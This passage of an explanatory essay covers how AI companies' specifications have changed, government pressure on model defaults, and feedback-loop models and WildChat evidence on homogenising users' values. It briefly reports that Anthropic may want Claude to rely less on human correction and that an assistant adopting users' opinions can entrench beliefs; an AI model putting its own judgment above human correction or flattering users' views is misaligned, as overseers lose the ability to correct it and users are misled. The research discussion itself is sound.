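The companies' specifications offer a partial test of both sides. OpenAI has published dated versions since 2024:

| Date | Main changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | First draft, with defaults of taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind |
| February 2025 | Major rewrite, with more emphasis on intellectual freedom and a section called "Seek the truth together" |
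| September 2025 | Rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf, and a new top level of authority |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and a rule about supporting users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on false premises and on how assistants should relate to teenagers |

Objectivity was a default for OpenAI's models in 2024 and still was in 2026. The company has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise that objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It has kept the basic arrangement of a few hard rules and many adjustable defaults.

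Other parts changed in substance. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a user insists that the Earth is flat. The ideal assistant mentions the scientific consensus once and then says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI listed a reply that firmly disagreed as wrong. Nine months later, OpenAI was asking its models to give critical feedback where appropriate. The company also changed its view of the model's purpose. The 2024 draft included "Benefit humanity" among the broad principles for the model's behaviour, but OpenAI now describes this as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue it on their own.

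OpenAI's October 2025 rule about users' ties to other people is the closest to the job offer case. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither a business nor a user can override it, and included examples about relationship advice. The rule is mainly meant to keep people from becoming isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It shows that a company can choose to protect human connection in its specification, though it doesn't settle how to weigh a partner against a promotion.

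Anthropic made fewer public revisions, but a larger change. Its constitution of May 2023 was a list of principles, some of them adapted from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Claude struggled to apply these principles to situations they didn't cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document meant to teach the chatbot "how to think, not just what to do" (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, 2026). The 2023 list included principles about how people outside the West might see an answer, and the 2026 text keeps that concern in a new form by warning against making people's views more alike.

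The publication dates only roughly show when behaviour changed. In late 2025, before Anthropic had published the new text, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic soon confirmed it had used the document in training.

Most of OpenAI's updates since February 2025 added or clarified material, which fits Forethought's account of institutional inertia. But OpenAI and Anthropic both made large changes within three years of their first versions, and Anthropic's move from rules towards character is the kind of switch that Forethought expects to be difficult. The two companies' approaches have also diverged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition allows only one kind of assistant. OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people would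 disagree with the result, while Anthropic has said that it may later want Claude to rely less on human correction and more on its own sense of what is good. None of this shows that OpenAI couldn't abandon objectivity, and the company has given no sign of wanting to.

### Demands from governments

A company may also change a default because a government requires it. MacAskill and Davidson expect such demands to grow as AI becomes more powerful, since no government will want an AI that might help overthrow it. They suggest working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, so that governments don't make these demands during a crisis.

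In the United States the pressure has so far come mainly through government contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, though a company may find it easier to train one model for all its customers.

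The order complicates Forethought's view that an expectation of impartiality would expose a government's demand for a partisan model. The White House presented its demand as a defence of impartiality, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it wanted to exclude. Having to justify its demands as neutral constrains a government somewhat, but the government can also use that justification to change what counts as neutral.

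China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require assistants offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard set tests for this requirement. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. These rules entrench certain defaults because a developer that changed those defaults could lose the right to offer its service. But the rules cover only named subjects, and Chinese models still gave answers closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's on many ordinary moral questions.

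OpenAI generally forbids local versions of ChatGPT from overriding anything in the Model Spec above the level of a guideline, but makes an exception for legal compliance. It also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws.

In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department then signed a contract with OpenAI for replacement systems, according to the University of Oxford article on Claude's constitution. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and kept its restrictions. The case supports both sides of the argument about competition, since a company can keep an unpopular rule, but a powerful buyer can switch to a competitor.

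### Making defaults easier to change

A specification is easy to revise until the company has trained a model on it and users have got used to the result. Forethought recommends that companies create similar opportunities to revise existing behaviour. A company could write alternative specifications before it needs them and consult early with the people who would have to approve them, which would reduce the time needed to reach agreement. It could also prepare the training data and tests for the alternative and try it on a small internal model to uncover unexpected failures. It could then release the alternative to a limited group of users to give the public time to adjust.

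In the job offer case, a company could begin with several hundred dilemmas that set work against relationships and measure how much attention its assistant gives each side. It could then train a version with a different balance and ask users some months later what they thought of the advice. A trial like this need not be expensive, judging by how few prompts Phan and colleagues needed to make a small model's political answers more even. OpenAI already publishes a set of tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, but they can detect only departures from what the company has written down.

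Forethought's second recommendation is to watch for "wet cement" moments, when a new ability arrives and nobody has yet settled how an assistant should use it. One example is an assistant that deals with other people on its user's behalf. Forethought notes that Claude, when put in charge of a vending machine, might give a generous deal to anyone who asked nicely or might bargain extremely hard. Similarly, an assistant negotiating the job offer might push for the highest salary or for permission to work from the couple's current city, and it might or might not tell the employer that the partner wants to stay. Once employers and applicants were used to one approach, changing it would disrupt both.

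Some assistants can see or hear their surroundings. One that had overheard a user arguing with their partner could give better advice than one that knew only what the user typed, but many people would find that creepy. A company can't know the best behaviour for such assistants in advance, but it can avoid setting a precedent by accident and say publicly that its first choice is provisional.

### Protecting norms worth keeping

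The same preparations would make bad changes easier. A company with the data and tests to change its assistant's political behaviour within a week could do so for a good reason, or because a president had threatened its contracts. Forethought therefore also sees value in some inertia, because a company that openly abandoned an expected norm such as impartiality could face protests and calls for regulation.

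It is uncertain how strong this protection will be. Forethought expects it to grow if fewer companies can build leading models or if specifications become political documents, and to weaken if many developers offer very different assistants. Close public attention could also obstruct good changes. People might come to examine even small changes to specifications for signs that they favour an opposing side, as sports fans do with changes to a tournament's rules.

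A company could keep alternative versions ready so that changes are technically easy to make, but make them harder to hide by committing to publish any new text and give notice before it takes effect. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because anyone who wants to alter them has to do so explicitly. Its promise about system messages adds some protection against the quickest kind of change, a few new lines of instructions that most users would never see.

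The public can defend a norm only when it can tell that someone has broken it. People would soon notice an assistant that praised the president in every answer, but they would be much less likely to notice one that demanded slightly more evidence from one party's supporters than from the other's. Someone would have to keep publishing paired comparisons like those of Phan and colleagues to protect impartiality at that level of detail.

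## Models of the whole loop and a test on real usage

If users repeat an assistant's emphasis on careers and the next model learns from what they write, even a weak effect at each step could grow with every round. People's own priorities could instead counteract this effect each time. Experiments on a single step can't show which would happen, so researchers have used mathematical models, a simulation and a year of real conversations.

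### Counting an opinion twice

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI also learns every user's current belief, and every user learns the AI's.

A belief consists of a best guess and a precision, which grows with the number of measurements behind the guess. The standard way to merge two independent beliefs is to average the guesses, weighted by precision, and add the precisions. But the user's and the AI's beliefs aren't independent. The AI's belief already includes what the user told it in earlier rounds, and the user treats it as fresh evidence. The AI makes the same mistake with the user's belief, so both become more confident than the evidence justifies.

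A trust matrix records how much weight each listener gives each speaker. With two users it looks like this:

| Listener | Trust in the AI | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A trust level of 1 means that the listener finds the speaker's belief as reliable as their own. At 0.1 the listener cuts its precision to a tenth, and at 0 they ignore it or never hear it. For the AI, λ₁ stands for how strongly training makes it learn from each user. Precision then changes from one round to the next as follows:

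q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W · q(t)

Here p is each participant's precision from their own measurements, q is their precision after merging in what they heard, and W is the trust matrix.

A single user's measurement reaches the AI with weight λ₁, and the AI passes it back to N − 1 users, each of whom gives it weight λ₂. After one round trip, the returned measurement's total weight among the users is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the original. The long-run outcome depends on whether this product is above 1.

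If the product is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last, and the users together end up counting each measurement ten times. This makes them overconfident, but their average still approaches the truth because they overcount all measurements equally. If the product is 1.1, the echoes grow stronger, and after 100 round trips the users have counted the first measurement about 150,000 times but one that arrived ten trips later only about 58,000 times. Early measurements permanently keep this advantage, so later ones can't correct them.

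Qiu and colleagues prove that a group always settles on the true value if it is at or below the threshold and has no chance of doing so above it. In all 15 of their simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a wrong value.

With N = 101 and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. Such a group still finds the truth, though it becomes overconfident first. With slightly more trust on either side, it never finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, because people and the AI could discount each other's beliefs almost tenfold and still fail to find the truth.

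The final error can still be small, though. For 101 participants with equal trust levels and a product of 1.1, the equations imply a typical final error of about a fiftieth of the error in one measurement, because the group has pooled the equivalent of about 2,500 measurements by the time its belief becomes fixed. But the group can then no longer learn, so if the early measurements shared a flaw, it would keep most of the resulting error however good the later evidence was.

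Values have no true number to measure, but people still learn about them. Someone who has moved for work three times and regretted it has learned something about how much a relationship matters to them. If values behaved like the beliefs in this model, then in a group above the threshold that experience would hardly change what the assistant says, or even what the person thinks.

### Trust, friends and outside checks

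The basic model assumes that trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extend the proof to trust that varies, as long as it varies slowly and the group stays clearly above the threshold. The extension doesn't cover people losing faith in an assistant, which could end lock-in in this model. If trust fell until the product was 0.9, the surplus weight of the old evidence would shrink by a tenth with each round trip, and the group would start learning again.

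A popular assistant may still be under the threshold, because trust levels can fall as the number of users grows. If they didn't, the formula would put an assistant with a million users over the threshold at trust levels just above 0.001. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member of a large group less weight, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Training may also reduce the weight of each user. If a company trains on a fixed number of preferences however many customers it has, λ₁ falls as N rises and their product stays the same.

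In the AI version of the model, users never talk to one another. Contact between them sounds like a safeguard, but the equations imply the opposite. If every user also gives their friends a total weight of f, and double-counts what the friends say, the group gets stuck once

f + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Someone who trusts each of six friends at 0.2 has an f of 1.2, so a community of such people would lock in its early beliefs even without AI. Groups of friends do talk themselves into errors, but if lock-in happened this easily, hardly any community could ever change its mind. People presumably correct for some of the double counting, for example by asking a friend where they heard something. Users could also correct for it in an assistant's advice if they knew how much of that advice came from people like them.

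The model also leaves out outside checks such as fact-checking, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a reliable source to it would not help much. Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially, while a source that only takes measurements adds evidence at a steady rate, so the echo soon outweighs it. To help more, the source would have to lead people to trust the AI less.

The model's most important omission for default behaviour is that its AI has no leaning of its own. The AI amplifies whatever the group happened to believe early on, so the model can't show what happens to a priority that came from a grader or a specification.

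### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tested the idea in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

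In each round, every simulated person told the authority their belief, heard its view and stated an updated belief in fewer than ten words. A larger model then placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. The authority got its views from the group, but the prompts described it as an expert.

On all four topics, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9, and this pattern held across eight runs. In the Ginsburg debate, the simulated people started in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had clustered tightly around 0.9.

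The prompts make this less surprising. They told the simulated people that they were keen to update their beliefs, forbade them to call the issue complex and required them to take an unambiguous stance. Those instructions make a group more likely to finish near one end of the scale. The 100 people were also copies of one model, so they may have agreed because they shared its leanings. A run in which the authority never saw the group's beliefs would help separate these influences from the effect of the loop.

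One of the simpler simulations used rule-based agents, with a language model only as the authority. The agents began undecided about whether Barack Obama was a good president and ended up about 89 per cent sure that he was. It is again unclear whether the loop amplified a chance fluctuation or the language model contributed a default view of its own.

In an earlier design, simulated users talked to a tutor and then updated a shared list of 100 statements, adding new ones and moving others up or down. Statements that fell below the hundredth place were deleted. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually took over the whole list (research integrity in one, and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other). The effect vanished when the researchers stopped cutting the list to 100 items, and they abandoned the design. Similarly, in work on model collapse, keeping the original human text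 could prevent the collapse.

### What retraining does to a default

In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) do give the AI a default, but their model is about writing style, and they say it doesn't cover opinions or reasoning.

They describe a style by how often a writer uses each of several features. Take just one, the share of letters that open with the main point. Each author has a preferred share r, which never changes, and a conformity level c between 0 and 1, which measures how far they adapt to the model's share q. If the model stays the same, the author's actual share p gradually approaches:

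p = (1 − c) · r + c · q

The researchers compare three kinds of model. A fixed model keeps its default forever. A retrained model moves towards the average of what the authors now write. A personalised model gives each author a separate copy, which learns partly from that author's text and partly from everyone's.

Suppose that Ana prefers to open 0.8 of her letters with the main point and Ben 0.2 of his, that both have a conformity of 0.5, and that the model's default is 0.9. In the long run, the equations give:

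| Kind of model | Ana | Ben | Gap | The model's own share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Retrained on both authors | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Personalised, two-thirds of feedback from the author's own text | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.65 for Ana, 0.35 for Ben |

The fixed model pulls both authors towards 0.9, and Ana overshoots her own preference. With retraining, the gap between them is equally small, but the original default disappears and the model ends up at 0.5, the average of the two authors' preferences.

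This can happen quickly. If Ana and Ben adapt fully to each model and the company trains the next one only on their latest text, the model's share falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. Its distance from Ana and Ben's average preference halves with every generation. With a conformity of 0.9, that distance would shrink by only a tenth each time.

So retraining on users alone can erase a developer's default. Thejaswi and colleagues don't model a developer that restores the default, but the result follows from their fixed case. If post-training returns every new model to 0.9, Ana and Ben always face a share of 0.9 and end up at 0.85 and 0.55. If each new model instead gives equal weight to the company's 0.9 and to Ana and Ben's current average, its share settles at about 0.77, so even partial restoration preserves much of the default.

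A company does something like this whenever it trains a new model to follow the same behavioural specification. It may also do so accidentally by reusing preference data with a leaning nobody has noticed. In both cases the default lasts because the company keeps supplying it, and it would fade if the company stopped.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Ana and Ben never change what they prefer. If they instead have no fixed preference and move halfway towards the model in each round, and the company again trains only on their latest text, then Ana, Ben and the model all settle at 0.7, halfway between Ana and Ben's original average and the default. The default's effect is then permanent, even if the company does nothing more to maintain it. Whether the loop erases or entrenches a default therefore depends on whether people keep preferences of their own. In the experiment by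 Rahman and colleagues, the shift in value priorities had mostly gone by the next task, which suggests that people do keep them, at least after one conversation.

The shares could stand, only as an illustration, for how much weight Ana and Ben give their careers. Ben, who started at 0.2, would give his career slightly more than half the weight after long use of a fixed assistant, which might be enough for him to accept a job offer he would once have refused. An assistant retrained only on its users would move him to 0.35. Thejaswi and colleagues haven't fitted their equations to data even for writing style, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict anyone's values.

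Retraining also gives the most influence to the people who conform least. If Ana's conformity were 0.9 and Ben's 0.1, the retrained model would settle at 0.26, close to Ben's preference. This is because Ana adjusts so much to the model that her text shows little of her own preference, while Ben's text mostly reflects his. The committed minority in the experiment on naming faces gained influence in a similar way, by never adjusting to anyone.

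When people conform to different degrees, retraining can also leave a smaller gap between them than a fixed model does. With these values, Ana and Ben would end up 0.62 apart with the fixed model and about 0.11 apart with the retrained one. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with varying conformity and found the least variety with retraining and the most with personalisation.

### The price of monoculture

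Writers can choose how much to conform. An applicant for the job in the other city may let an assistant polish the covering letter because employers like polished letters. If all the applicants do this, their letters become harder to tell apart, and each applicant makes it a little harder for the others to stand out.

Thejaswi and colleagues turn this into a game in which three things matter to a writer: the reward for being close to the standard style (b), the cost of departing from one's own style (a), and the value of being different from other writers (v). If these are the same for everyone and b is greater than v, each writer's best choice of conformity is:

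c = (b − v) / (b − v + a)

If b is no greater than v, nobody conforms. The level of conformity best for the writers as a group comes from the same formula with 2v in place of v, because each writer's distinctiveness also benefits the others. With b = 3, a = 1 and v = 1, writers choose a conformity of two-thirds, although one-half would be better for all of them.

The price of monoculture is the variety the group would have at its best level of conformity, divided by the variety it actually has. The researchers base variety on squared differences between writers, so the ratio in this example is (1/2)² / (1/3)² = 2.25. When b is between v and 2v, everyone conforms to some degree even though all would be better off if nobody did. The ratio has no general upper limit and can become very large if writers care much more about being different from others than about keeping their own style.

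If nobody values being different, the price is 1, meaning that the group loses nothing by conforming. Shared conventions then simply make writing clearer. The basic result also assumes that writers' peculiarities are unrelated. If two writers share a peculiarity, one may become more distinctive when the other conforms.

As in the model by Castro and colleagues, the group loses variety because people accept a default, though here they accept it for approval rather than to save effort.

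### When personalisation preserves variety

With a shared model, equal conformity levels shrink every difference between authors to 1 − c of its original size. Personalisation makes the remaining differences larger by a factor of:

1 / (1 − ρc)

Here ρ is the fraction of a personalised model's new feedback that comes from the author's own text. For Ana and Ben, with ρ at two-thirds and c at 0.5, the factor is 1.5, which widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.45. If ρ is 0, every copy learns only from the whole group and personalisation has no effect. If ρ is 1, Ana and Ben return to 0.8 and 0.2.

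The simulations show the same pattern. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the final diversity score rose from about 0.057 to 0.171, close to the starting score of 0.175. Even with personalisation, diversity fell for the first few rounds because all the copies began with the same default. It recovered only as the copies diverged.

Personalisation works in this model because what authors write reveals their preferences. Someone asking how to weigh a job against a relationship may have revealed very little, so even a personalised assistant might fall back on its default.

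Personalisation can also preserve variety between people while making each person harder to change. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising an AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, a user and a personal AI get stuck if λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, which requires at least one of them to trust the other's belief more than its own. An assistant that readily adopts its user's opinions might meet that condition. Ana could then become ever more certain that careers come first, and Ben that they don't.

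### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the data. The version they used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, starting in April 2023. They removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same text as many others, since most of these probably came from software.

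They wanted to know whether users' messages became less varied, especially after OpenAI replaced one model version with another. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". The researchers arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad groups near the root. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

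Their main measure of diversity takes two random concepts, u and v, and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |T(u,v)| ] / log |T|

|T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T(u,v)| is the number in that branch, and E is the average over many pairs. If two concepts have nothing in common, only the whole tree contains both. D is 1 if this is true of every pair, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000.

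The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Users may have used the stronger and weaker models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden subjects. When all concepts were included, diversity fell for both models.

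The version changes gave more consistent results. The researchers had enough data to test three of them, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three. The evidence is weakest for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo change, where other measures of value-laden diversity showed no significant fall and one pointed slightly upwards.

They also followed individual users, which helps to rule out a change in who was using the site as the explanation. This analysis covered the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for each person's identity, language and stage of use, among other things. On the main measure, with 181 users, diversity was lower after more version changes, but the result just missed the usual standard for significance (p = .07). Of the other five measures, two were significant (p about .03) and three were far from it (p = .35, .50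 and .98), though all five also showed lower diversity.

### Other explanations for the breaks

The version-change results come from a regression kink design. Researchers fit one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then test whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences, such as the gradual spread of AI to new professions, should change smoothly and so produce no kink. Qiu and colleagues summarise their findings as "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but a kink is a change in slope, so diversity may start to fall faster without dropping on the day of the version change.

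The design fails if something else changes abruptly on the same date, and a new version of a model brings several changes at once. It may write code better, refuse more requests or give longer answers, and any of these could change what people ask next. The break would support the feedback loop only if it came from the new version having learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, and the test can't isolate that cause. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and describe the evidence as early-stage.

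The changing mix of users is another problem, especially for the trends over the whole year. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Similar turnover on WildChat could produce a trend in diversity even if no individual user changed. The analysis of individual users guards against this, but its result is weaker.

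WildChat is also unusual, although Qiu and colleagues assume that its conversations broadly resemble the use of OpenAI's models in general. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even its occasional users behaved more like Copilot's most active users. Creative writing made up 21.6 per cent of occasional WildChat users' conversations, compared with 3.5 per cent for occasional Copilot users. Requests to generate text also grew from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent of WildChat conversations between spring 2023 and late summer 2024. That shift could easily change the range of concepts in people's messages without changing what they value.

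A search of the research literature in December 2026 found no direct replication. The closest study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), used 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users in the same collection to examine how people word their requests. The more committed users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions, but kept bringing new kinds of task.

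Each person's phrasing therefore became less varied, but Zhu and colleagues found no sign that users were becoming more like one another. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting with their wording again. Switching models is different from getting an update to the current one, and the study measured phrasing, not values. Still, it shows that habit can make a person's messages less varied without any feedback loop, and that a new model can make them more varied again.

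Even a perfectly measured fall in diversity would be weak evidence about values, because the concepts show what people discuss and not what they think about it. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts. The filter for morality, politics and religion might also leave out conversations about the job offer. People's values could converge even while their topics became more diverse, if they applied the same priorities to a wider range of subjects.

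Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments with their users, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test the whole loop, a company could make two versions of its next model, only one of which learns from recent users' conversations. It could then randomly assign people to one version or the other and compare the two groups' value priorities.
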